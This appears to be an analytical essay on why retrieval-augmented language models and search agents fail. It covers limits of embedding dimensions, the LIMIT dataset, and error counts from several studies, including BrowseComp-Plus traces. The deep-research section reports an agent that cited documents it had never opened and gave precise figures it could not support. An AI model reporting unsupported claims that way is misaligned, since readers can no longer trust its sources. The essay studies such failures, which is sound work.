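If a search finds each of four facts with probability 0.9, and the four outcomes are independent, it finds all four with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66% of the time. To find all four 90% of the time, it would have to find each one 97.4% of the time. With $a_1$ and $a_0$ as before, missing evidence would cause 71% of errors on four-fact questions and 35% on single-fact questions, with the same retriever and model. In practice, $a_1$ would probably also be lower on four-fact questions, since a longer chain of reasoning leaves more room for mistakes, and that would reduce the difference.

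Real searches are not independent, because an agent that misses the first fact is less likely to find the next. The agent that took William Cooper Nell for the publisher of The North Star had no reason to look up Douglass's wife. Suppose an agent finds the first of two facts 90% of the time, and then finds the second 90% of the time if it has the first but only 10% of the time if it doesn't. It finds both 81% of the time. A researcher who scored the two passages separately would record recall of 90% and 82%, which multiply to 74%. The product is too low because the misses tend to fall on the same questions.

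Average recall therefore leaves $c$ quite uncertain. If recall is 90% for each of four facts, $c$ can be anywhere from 60%, when no question has more than one miss, to 90%, when all the misses fall on the same questions.

An agent can also retry a failed search. If the second attempt at each fact had an independent 90% chance of success, the agent would find each fact 99% of the time and all four 96% of the time. But the second attempt may well fail for the same reason as the first. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embedding retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that lightweight classifiers can predict these blind spots. Rewording a query about such an entity may not help much.

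### What the embedding dimension limits

Some misses might be unavoidable for a given type of retriever. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how many different sets of documents a single-vector retriever can return. Such a retriever represents each query and each document as one vector, or embedding, of $d$ numbers.

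Suppose a corpus has $n$ documents and all vectors have length 1. For every possible set of $k$ documents, we want some query that scores each document in the set above every document outside it, by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Weller and colleagues showed that this requires

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

where the left side is the number of possible sets. To see why, take two different sets, one document that belongs only to the first and another that belongs only to the second. The query for the first set must score the first document higher by $2\gamma$, and the query for the second set must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart. So balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. The large ball has $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ times the volume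 of a small one, which caps the number of queries and therefore the number of sets.

Embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs and 52 for all sets of ten, given a gap of 0.2. Weller and colleagues consider this gap roughly standard. In their table, the minimum rises to 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

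The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the required gap. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that $2k$ dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size if any gap will do. Their construction may need numbers of unlimited precision, so nobody could build it for a large corpus. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues also derived the largest possible gap, which for a large corpus is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.1 for sets of 100. A gap of 0.2 is then impossible in any number of dimensions, so the entries for sets of 100 and 1,000 in the table by Weller and colleagues don't show that longer vectors would solve the problem.

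Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that getting close to the largest possible gap requires on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from a million documents to a billion raises this quantity by only 56% for sets of four, which helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work on enormous corpora.

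Multi-hop questions usually need two to four passages. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the formula of Weller and colleagues gives a minimum of 22 dimensions for retrieving every possible set of four. Real embeddings have far more, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain why a retriever misses a passage in MuSiQue.

These are minimums, and training may need more dimensions. Weller and colleagues had an optimizer adjust the vectors directly, without any text, to try to give every pair of documents a query that returned it. With 18 dimensions, this stopped working at about 99 documents, although the formula requires only 4 dimensions for 100. They fitted a cubic curve to such results and estimated a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions, but this is a long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 45 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a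 different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

### The LIMIT dataset and the replies

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short, invented profiles that list what people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as apples, and exactly two profiles qualify. All the correct profiles come from a pool of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so almost every pair in the pool is the answer to some query. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

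| Retriever | Full LIMIT: recall in top 100 | 46 profiles: recall in top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed (single-vector) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embed (single-vector) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever (single-vector) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The task is easy. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together and answered every query correctly. The embedding models generally did better with more dimensions, and Weller and colleagues concluded that dimension was a fundamental limit.

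Later papers dispute that explanation. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five dimensions are enough in principle to represent LIMIT's answers, because each query has only two answers. Even the optimizer in the experiment by Weller and colleagues needed only 12 dimensions for the 46 profiles. S and colleagues attribute much of the failure to unfamiliar text, since few documents in a model's training data are long lists of unrelated likes. In their tests, fine-tuning (further training on similar examples) raised single-vector recall in the top ten from about 1% to about 40%.

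Weller and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning but reached only 2.8%. Their training examples used none of the things named in the test queries, while S and colleagues split the queries at random. This may explain part of the difference. In both studies, single-vector models were far from solving the task unless trained on the test queries themselves.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more directly in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*. They froze the document vectors for 20 datasets and used the known answers to compute a good query vector for each question. These vectors achieved recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets. Models that had to produce the query vector from the question's text rarely exceeded 50%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the relevant documents,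 a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached 98.2% on its training questions but 24.5% on new ones.

The high ceiling is less impressive than it sounds, because when a question has one gold document, using that document's own vector as the query will always rank it first. But the result suggests that the main difficulty is mapping a new question to the right place among the document vectors. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods might reduce this difficulty.

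Corpus size also affects recall, separately from the proved limit. When S and colleagues added passages from a web-search dataset to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, single-vector recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. Adding irrelevant documents can therefore lower $c$ in the accuracy formula, even if the questions and the model stay the same.

LIMIT is also an extreme case. Weller and colleagues measured how much the queries' relevant documents overlap, and scored LIMIT at 28.5 and HotpotQA at 0.11. Retrievers' scores on LIMIT are therefore a poor guide to how often they will miss passages needed for ordinary multi-hop questions.

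### What other kinds of search escape

Keyword search in effect gives every word its own dimension, so the limit hardly affects it, but it does poorly when a document and a query use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. This weakness is a serious drawback for multi-hop questions like the North Star one.

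Multi-vector retrieval keeps a vector for each token. It matches each query vector to the most similar vector in the document and averages the similarity scores, so one item in a long list can still match strongly. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a multi-vector model that found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new LIMIT queries, while their single-vector Qwen3 model found 6.8%.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proved that single vectors of the same total size cannot always approximate multi-vector scores. A search engine only needs the right ranking, though, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that moderately sized single vectors can rank Jayaram's example correctly. It also identified a family of queries for which single vectors fail. Each query has $m$ conditions, and a document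 can satisfy each condition in several ways. To rank the documents correctly, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with $m$, while the size of a multi-vector representation grows only as $m^6$. On ANDOR, the paper's shopping benchmark of such queries, multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-vector models after fine-tuning.

Repeated queries are another way to avoid the limit, because the theorem restricts only what a single query can return. An agent that looks up one fact at a time can assemble a set of documents that no single query would retrieve. For each document, the agent still has to write a query with a nearby embedding, which Wikum and colleagues found difficult. Splitting up queries also would not help with LIMIT, because the agent can't break "who likes apples?" into anything simpler.

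According to the LIMIT researchers, quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, a system has hit the geometric limit if it consistently retrieves only one of the documents it needs. But a multi-hop search that misses the linking fact produces the same pattern. Searching again with the linking name in the query, such as "Frederick Douglass wife", can help distinguish the two causes. If the missing passage then appears, the vectors had enough dimensions to retrieve it, and the agent needed a better query.

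## Error counts from failed answers labelled one by one

The most direct way to find out why a system gives wrong answers is to collect its failures and label each one with its cause. Several teams have done this, and their results range from missing evidence causing half of the errors to missing evidence and faulty reasoning causing nearly equal shares. A researcher or a language model assigned most of the labels without checking them against gold passages.

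*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) is an early list of such failures, based on case studies from research, education and biomedicine. Three of the failure points concern missing evidence: the corpus lacks the answer, the retriever ranks the right document too low, or the system finds the document but drops it before it reaches the model. In the other four, the model overlooks an answer in its input, or gives one that is in the wrong format, at the wrong level of detail or incomplete. Engineers can use the list to decide where to look, but it has no counts to show which failure is most common.

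### Trivia and multi-hop questions

In *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers each question twice and then picks one of the answers. One answer comes from memory and the other from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They sampled 100 errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that mostly need a single fact, and classified 51 as "lack of evidence", 20 as partial matches, 14 as reasoning errors, 12 as selection errors (the model picked the wrong answer when the other was right) and 3 as formatting errors.

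An error counted as lack of evidence only if the passages were insufficient and the model also didn't know the answer. The passages may therefore have been insufficient in some selection errors too, where the model remembered the answer but picked the wrong response. Leaving out the 23 partial matches and formatting errors would also raise the share of lack-of-evidence errors from 51% to 66%. But with a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 51% runs from 41% to 61%, so the count doesn't show that missing evidence caused most of the failures.

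Retrieval failures made up a similar share of errors on TriviaQA, 47%, in a quite different system, described in *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025). This system splits a question into parts, searches for each, and compares the evidence with a checklist of required facts. If something is missing, it writes new queries, usually for up to three rounds. Both systems retrieved five passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may partly explain the similar shares.

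Aghajani Asl and colleagues had a language model label 200 errors, 50 each from TriviaQA and three multi-hop datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue), and human experts checked the labels. Retrieval failures accounted for 65 errors (32.5%) and generation failures, in which the model had the right evidence but still answered wrongly, for 62 (31%). The checklist step accounted for another 49 (24.5%). The remaining 24 came from splitting the question badly (18), rewriting queries (3) and filtering out useful passages (3).

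TriviaQA accounted for about 23 of the 65 retrieval failures, so retrieval failures made up only about 28% of all failures on the three multi-hop sets. Checklist errors made up 28–32% of failures on those sets. Aghajani Asl and colleagues conclude that on complex questions the main difficulty moves from finding information to reasoning about it.

That conclusion depends on how one classifies the checklist errors. Some are faulty inferences from the documents, such as misreading a family relationship. In others, the system treated its evidence as complete too early and stopped searching, which would count as missing evidence under a strict rule. The published figures don't separate the two. Missing evidence therefore caused between 32.5% of the errors, if only the retrieval failures lacked evidence, and 69%, if every error except the generation failures lacked some.

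Sampling equally from the four datasets also affects the total. One version of the system gets about 15% of TriviaQA questions and 53% of MuSiQue questions wrong, so TriviaQA makes up a larger share of the sample than of the system's errors. Weighting each dataset by its number of errors would lower the share of retrieval failures slightly, to about 30%.

### Labels that don't match their names

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that built A-RAG) tested agents on 621 questions about medicine and biology, finance, maps, videos, general web topics or a mix of these. With web search as its only tool, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 38.2% correctly. The paper attributes 39.6% of GPT-5's failures to "retrieval miss" and 28.2% to "overgeneralization". The other 32.2% were attributed to tool misuse, reasoning gaps, confirmation bias and misunderstanding the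 question.

Retrieval misses, at 39.6%, are a broader class than missing evidence. The label applies when the agent doesn't pick out an important fact that its tools or knowledge base contain, and the examples include overlooking relevant facts. An agent that never found a page and an agent that read the page but missed the fact could both get this label. Overgeneralization may be closer to missing evidence, because the team defines it as guessing or inventing details when the evidence is insufficient. Depending on how many retrieval misses were overlooked facts, missing evidence could account for about 28% to 68% of the failures, or more if the smaller classes include some cases of it.

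Du, Zhang and colleagues also attribute 22.4% of failures to using or selecting tools incorrectly. Elsewhere they apply the labels "usage error" and "selection error" to individual tool calls, so the 22.4% may be a share of calls rather than of wrong answers.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, labelled a much larger set of 847 failed questions. Their system, REALM-Retrieve, interrupts a model's long chain of reasoning to search when a step appears uncertain. In 43% of the failures, the corpus lacked the required information. In 31%, the system searched while the model was still exploring approaches, which could commit it to a hypothesis too soon. The other 26% involved badly formed queries, such as ones that confused Washington the person with Washington the state.

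Corpus gaps and bad queries together make up 69% of the failures, but this isn't strong support for missing evidence as the main cause, because the scheme has no label for a model that had all the evidence and reasoned badly. The three labels add up to 100%, so either no such failures occurred or the researchers put them somewhere else. They don't say who assigned the labels or which test set the questions came from.

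The 43% figure for corpus gaps is also puzzling. Guo and colleagues say that these gaps mostly concerned specialised fields and events after 2023, but they tested the system on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which are too old to ask about such events. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia, so a suitable copy of it should contain most of the answers. A-RAG's builders found the answer missing from the corpus in only 6% of the MuSiQue failures they read. The 43% may therefore come from a different set of questions, or from a corpus that didn't match the tests.

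### Which failures enter the count

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to a research analyst's work. The agents had to use a frozen collection of files to make forecasts, such as which new papers would be cited most, which would win awards and what a professor would work on next. They could run commands and Python programs on the files but had no internet access. Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,759 runs, of which 630 ended in a correct answer, 625 ended in a wrong one and 504 hit the interaction limit without finishing.

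The published breakdown of the wrong answers covers 615 runs. It attributes 232 (37.7%) to reasoning errors and 223 (36.3%) to "retrieval/tooling", which combines missing evidence with faulty tool use. The other runs stopped too early (53), broke the required format (46), misunderstood the task (32) or misread evidence (29). The two largest classes differ by only nine runs, and merging related labels reverses their order, since retrieval/tooling plus early stops gives 276 runs and reasoning plus misread evidence gives 261.

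The 504 unfinished runs matter more. In most of them, the agent repeated the same steps or used up its budget, and the judge often traced the problem to finding or parsing information. If all of them counted as retrieval or tooling failures, that class would make up 65% of failures and reasoning errors 21%. The 65% is an upper limit, since some agents probably got stuck for other reasons. Reasoning and retrieval errors are nearly equal only among runs that produced an answer.

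The task also makes reasoning errors more likely, because the agent has to forecast future events and may get them wrong even if it finds every relevant file. The questions in *InfoMosaic-Bench* should instead produce more failed searches than ordinary questions, because Du, Zhang and colleagues kept rewriting each one until an agent with only web search could no longer answer it. They then gave GPT-5 only web search and labelled its failures, although it still answered over a third of the questions.

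A study of the stages after retrieval can exclude missing evidence altogether. *TASR-RAG* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves candidate documents once, then splits the question into steps and reranks the same documents for each step. If a researcher studied how well the splitting worked using only questions whose evidence was among the candidates, every error in that sample would have occurred after retrieval, even if the retriever had missed the evidence for half of all questions.

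The table sets the five counts side by side. The percentages are shares of wrong answers, under each team's own definitions.

| Study | System and questions | Errors labelled | Labeller | Nearest label to missing evidence | Nearest label to reasoning failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 100 | Researchers | Lack of evidence, 51% | Reasoning error, 14% |
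| Aghajani Asl and colleagues | FAIR-RAG, TriviaQA and three multi-hop sets | 200 | Language model, checked by experts | Retrieval failure, 32.5% | Generation failure, 31% |
| Du, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 with web search, six domains | Not given | Not given | Retrieval miss, 39.6% | Reasoning gap, part of the remaining 32.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | REALM-Retrieve, test set not given | 847 | Not given | Corpus gap, 43%; bad query, 26% | None |
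| Ye and colleagues | Agents forecasting from files | 615 | Gemini 3 Pro | Retrieval/tooling, 36.3% | Reasoning error, 37.7% |

Averaging these figures wouldn't give a rate for retrieval-augmented models in general. A corpus gap is only one way evidence can be missing, while "retrieval/tooling" also includes mistakes unrelated to missing evidence. The questions range from trivia to forecasts, and nobody chose them to represent what users ask.

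### Agents that search the web and write reports

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that look for one obscure fact on the web ("deep search") and agents that write long reports from many sources ("deep research"). For deep search, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B in the same agent framework. They used 100 questions from BrowseComp, 100 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, 103 text-only questions from the general-assistant test GAIA, and 100 from the Chinese search test XBench-DS.

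GPT-5 judged the traces with the correct answers in hand. It used five error labels:

- Ineffective query: the agent's queries are vague, badly aimed or repetitive.
- Premature stopping: the agent answers before it has all the evidence.
- Surface-level skimming: the agent relies on search snippets without opening the pages.
- Rabbit hole: the agent spends many steps on barely relevant material.
- Observation neglect: the agent retrieves relevant information but doesn't use it.

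Each cell below gives the count for GPT-5-mini, then the count for MiroThinker.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective query | 41 / 47 | 20 / 25 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Premature stopping | 20 / 4 | 38 / 1 | 41 / 12 | 75 / 1 |
| Surface-level skimming | 20 / 17 | 14 / 9 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 3 |
| Rabbit hole | 3 / 9 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 2 |
| Observation neglect | 2 / 12 | 1 / 8 | 1 / 12 | 2 / 18 |
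| No error | 14 / 17 | 27 / 45 | 53 / 64 | 19 / 72 |
| Wrong answers | 85 / 83 | 71 / 58 | 45 / 38 | 59 / 27 |

GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker made different kinds of errors on the same questions. Premature stopping makes up 60% of GPT-5-mini's error labels but 9% of MiroThinker's. MiroThinker searched for longer but often wrote poor queries, and it overlooked retrieved information (observation neglect) far more often than GPT-5-mini did. The mix of errors also depends on the test. Ineffective queries account for about half of MiroThinker's error labels on BrowseComp, while observation neglect accounts for 18 of its 28 labels on XBench-DS.

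These labels describe how a run went, and a flawed run can still end in a correct answer. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini gave 59 wrong answers, but the judge labelled 75 runs "premature stopping", so at least 16 of those runs reached the right answer. Only 25 runs had any other label, including "no error", so at least 34 of the 59 wrong answers still came from runs labelled "premature stopping".

Four of the five error labels describe a search that went badly, and none describes an agent that finds all the evidence, uses it and draws the wrong conclusion. The judge's printed instructions define success as having retrieved all the necessary information, so a reasoning failure on complete evidence would count as a success. The four search labels make up 98% of GPT-5-mini's error labels and 76% of MiroThinker's. These shares seem to favour missing evidence as the main cause, but they leave out reasoning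 failures of this kind.

Those instructions also list different labels from the results. Missing information, the label for agents that never found the core facts, appears only in the instructions, while observation neglect and surface-level skimming appear only in the results. Yu and colleagues may have printed a different version of the instructions from the one they used. They developed the labels by reading sample traces themselves, but they don't report how often people agreed with GPT-5's choices.

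The judge also checked each of MiroThinker's 19,574 steps for faults in tool use and flagged 37% of them. Malformed calls and invented tool names made up only 11% of the flagged steps. The most common fault, at 36%, was using a tool for the wrong purpose, such as pasting a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. Another 28% used a general tool where a specialised one would have been better, and in 16% a website blocked the agent.

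The count for specialised tools is doubtful, because Yu and colleagues say the agent had only a search tool and a page reader, while the judge's instructions list several others. Faulty steps also predicted wrong answers poorly. The judge flagged 72% of steps on GAIA, where the agent answered 63% of questions correctly, but only 25% on BrowseComp, where the agent answered 17% correctly. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, but the GAIA result shows that agents can often recover from a bad tool call.

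For deep research, the team compared two systems on 100 report-writing tasks. Open-deep-research, running on GPT-5, didn't stick to the assignment in 51 reports and made claims that its sources didn't support in 25. Step-deep-research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, didn't stick to the assignment in only 7 but made unsupported claims in 80. The judge found neglected contradictions or one-sided sourcing in 10 of Open-deep-research's reports and 23 of Step-deep-research's. A report could have more than one error. The systems differ in both the model and the software around it, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

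In a report on the economic effects of small airports, the agent gave precise figures for jobs and output, citing documents it had never managed to open. It lacked the evidence but could have said so. A better search might have prevented this error, as might a check that the agent had read every page it cited.

### What a count implies for repairs

A count of labelled failures can help a team find the weak points of its own system. It also gives a rough upper limit on how much fixing one cause of error could improve accuracy. The system of Weng and colleagues got 45.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, as judged by exact match with the answer key. If they defined errors this way, and lack of evidence caused 51% of them, supplying the evidence could raise accuracy by at most about 23 percentage points. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the model would still get some of those questions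 wrong, and a count of wrong answers alone isn't enough to work out how many.

The FAIR-RAG results show that trying to fix one cause of error can raise accuracy by much less than the error counts would allow. Generation failures made up 31% of the system's errors. Aghajani Asl and colleagues compared a version that used Llama-3-8B throughout with one that used Llama-3.1-70B to filter evidence, rewrite queries and write answers, and sent the hardest questions to DeepSeek-R1. With up to three rounds of search, the two versions differed in accuracy by less than one point on each of the four datasets. With two rounds, the version with larger models scored 0.9 to 1.8 points lower on all four. Letting the small model search twice instead of once raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points.

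These differences are approximate, since Llama-3-8B also graded the answers and agreed with a human expert 90% of the time. The researchers don't say which version produced the 200 labelled errors. If it was the one with larger models, the count includes only the generation failures that remained after the upgrade.

*InfoMosaic-Bench* includes a similar test for missing information. Its questions call for specialised sources, so Du, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the relevant databases and map, video or finance tools. Overall accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 38.6%. It rose from 36% to 46% on videos and from 33% to 40% on maps, but fell from 53% to 43% in medicine and biology and from 41% to 30% in finance. The team attributes the small overall gain to how agents plan, choose and time their tool calls. But for single-domain questions, the specialised tools replaced web search, so GPT-5 may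 have lost some evidence while gaining other evidence.

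## Search traces checked against documents known to hold the answer

Most of the counts above depend on someone's judgement of why a run failed, but BrowseComp-Plus allows a more mechanical check. Annotators have marked the documents that hold each answer, so a script can test whether any search in a failed run returned one of them. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, published in August 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran this check on 4,980 runs by six agents. For five of the six agents, more than half of the failed runs never retrieved such a document.

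### Six agents with the same search tool

Liu and colleagues gave all 830 questions to six open-weight models, three mid-sized (gpt-oss-120b, Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and three much larger (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1). All six ran in the same harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results. One tool searched the corpus with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and returned the opening of each of the top five documents. The other opened a document in full. A run ended without an answer if it reached 128 turns or 150 minutes, or if its text exceeded the model's context window.

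| Agent | Accuracy | Gold recall | Runs without an answer | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 |

Gold recall is the share of a question's gold documents that the agent's searches returned, averaged over all questions. Accuracy rises almost in step with gold recall but not with the number of searches, and the agent that searched most was the least accurate.

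Liu and colleagues call a failed run a "retrieval gap" if no search returned any gold document, and a "utilization gap" if at least one search did. They also use the wider set of evidence documents to split each class in two.

| What the searches returned | Label | Share, across the six agents |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence document | Directional retrieval gap | 55–67% of retrieval gaps |
| Evidence documents, but no gold | Last-hop retrieval gap | 33–45% of retrieval gaps |
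| Some of the gold documents | Boundary utilization gap | 29–43% of utilization gaps |
| All of the gold documents | True extraction failure | 57–71% of utilization gaps |

In a directional gap, the agent never reached the right subject, so refining its last few queries would not have helped. Directional gaps were the more common kind of retrieval gap for every agent.

Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of failures for five agents. For Kimi K2.6 they made up 48.0%, or about 123 of 256 failures, so five or six more would have brought its share to half or more. Liu and colleagues compare it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has nearly the same accuracy but more retrieval gaps than utilization gaps, and conclude that two agents with equal scores can need opposite fixes. That may be true, but given the published range, the two agents' shares could differ by as little as four points.

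### Runs that never gave an answer

These figures count unfinished runs as failures. Counting only runs that ended in a wrong answer greatly lowers the share of retrieval gaps for two agents, from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. So when either agent gave a wrong answer, it had usually found at least one gold document.

The percentages imply that about 194 of Tongyi's 315 unfinished runs (62%) and about 94 of Kimi's 137 (69%) had found no gold document. Without the evidence, these agents were less likely to guess and tended to keep searching until they ran out of room. Liu and colleagues explain the drop for Tongyi by noting that its unfinished runs had often found gold documents already, but if that were the main effect, leaving those runs out would have raised the share of retrieval gaps.

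Whether to include unfinished runs depends on the purpose of the analysis. An unfinished run isn't a wrong answer, so it falls outside a strict definition of missing-evidence failure, though a user who gets no answer would probably call it a failure. Excluding unfinished runs also makes the remaining questions easier. The other five agents scored only 10.5–59.0% on the questions where Tongyi overflowed its context window. The choice hardly matters for Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek, which left about 11 and 6 runs unfinished, too few to remove the majority of retrieval gaps.

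### Partial retrieval

Because one gold document is enough for a utilization gap, the boundary cases may hide missing evidence, as the any-passage rule does on MuSiQue.

Counting these boundary cases as missing evidence raises that category's share of Kimi K2.6's failures from 48.0% to 62.9%. The cases make up 28.6% of its utilization gaps, or 14.9% of its failures. With the same change, missing evidence accounts for 63% to 80% of failures in each of the six agents.

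That correction probably goes too far. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) notes that the BrowseComp-Plus corpus deliberately repeats each answer across documents, with a median of two copies and a maximum of ten, and that any one copy is enough. An agent that found one copy and missed another may still have had all the evidence it needed.

An agent that retrieves every gold document may still lack evidence. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) quotes a question that asks how old a woman's mother was when the woman was born. The question describes the woman as someone who claimed to be related to a CEO who was raised in Southern Africa and whose sister co-founded a film streaming service. The gold document contains the words "Her mother was 21". An agent that hasn't worked out who the CEO is could see this document in its results and have no reason to think it relevant. The paper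 also found gold documents that don't contain the answer, and a run that retrieved only one of those would still count as a utilization gap.

Searching for the answer's exact wording wouldn't fix the labels, because BrowseComp-Plus counts a document as gold even if it contains the answer only implicitly, and *RIVO* (2026) follows the same labelling rules.

The script also counts a gold document as found once it appears in the results, whether or not the agent opened it. The agents opened a median of only one to three documents per question, so they may never have seen the answer in some of the documents counted as found.

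### What remains when the evidence is there

To test whether the marked documents are sufficient, Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o without search tools. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones. The gold documents therefore contain enough information to answer most of the questions, at least once someone has picked them out. An agent has the harder task of recognising them among dozens of search results.

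The six agents averaged 59.5%, 28 points below the reader. The gap ranged from 13.4 points for GLM 5.1 to 49.5 for gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't measure the gain from better retrieval, because the test changed the model as well as the evidence. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Even with the evidence supplied, the reader got about 104 questions (12.5%) wrong.

Some utilization gaps may be correct answers that the grader rejected. Liu and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the answer key, character by character, and treated a similarity of 0.6 or more as a difference of format, punctuation or capitalization. Such answers made up 19.9% of wrong answers for Kimi K2.6, 18.6% for GLM 5.1 and 17.7% for Qwen3.5. They say cleaning up the text would recover these points with almost no effort.

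I doubt that most of these answers are just formatting slips. The similarity formula gives "1986" and "1987" a score of 0.75, so a wrong year would count as a formatting slip. GPT-4o had also read the answers for meaning and marked them wrong.

### The same question, with and without the evidence

A comparison of six averages can mislead, since a generally stronger model might both search and reason better. Liu and colleagues therefore compared agents that had answered the same question. On 366 of the 830 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. On these questions, agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents that found none.

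They also fitted a regression to 4,919 runs. In simplified form, for agent $a$ and question $q$,

$$\text{correct}_{aq} = \alpha_q + \beta\, r_{aq} + \gamma\, x_{aq} + \varepsilon_{aq}$$

where $r$ is gold recall, $x$ stands for habits such as repeating queries, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The term $\alpha_q$ is a question fixed effect, a separate baseline for each question. It absorbs everything that is the same for all six agents, such as an obscure topic, a badly labelled document or an answer that is easy to guess. What is left is the difference between agents on one question. An increase of one standard deviation in recall went with a 30-point higher chance of a correct answer, a far larger effect than that of any search habit.

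Fixed effects don't control for differences between the agents, and the agent that found the document may also be the better reasoner. Controlling for recall removed 56–60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b. The remaining 40–44% has some other source, and better use of the same documents is an obvious candidate.

Memory is a harder problem, because an agent that half remembers the answer can search for it by name, and the search will tend to return documents that contain it. The agent then finds the gold document partly because it remembered the answer. Liu and colleagues read the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents answer from memory, but it covers only agents that never retrieved a supporting page, so it misses any that remembered the answer and then searched to confirm it. They acknowledge that the test can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that guides the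 queries. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes probing this by removing every gold and evidence document from the index and seeing what agents still get right.

The comparison also provides no information on the other 464 questions, where the agents either all found the gold document or all missed it. It therefore can't identify documents that none of the agents could reach.

### Queries or retriever

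Gold recall ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1 with the same retriever. The retriever ranks documents by the query alone, so two agents that send the same query get the same five documents. The difference in recall must therefore come from the content of the queries. The number of searches doesn't explain it, since GLM 5.1 made fewer than half as many as gpt-oss-120b.

Malformed tool calls explain a small part of the spread. Tongyi DeepResearch often sent its query as a list when the harness expected a single string, so about one in nine of its searches never reached the retriever.

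Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval gaps are "query-side, not retriever-side", which is a stronger claim than the spread between agents can support. Differences in queries explain why some agents find more than others, but GLM 5.1 still missed about 21% of the gold documents, and a better retriever might have returned some of those for the same queries. Every agent was also limited to five results. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* found that even plain keyword search can supply most of the needed documents on this test if it is well configured and returns enough results.

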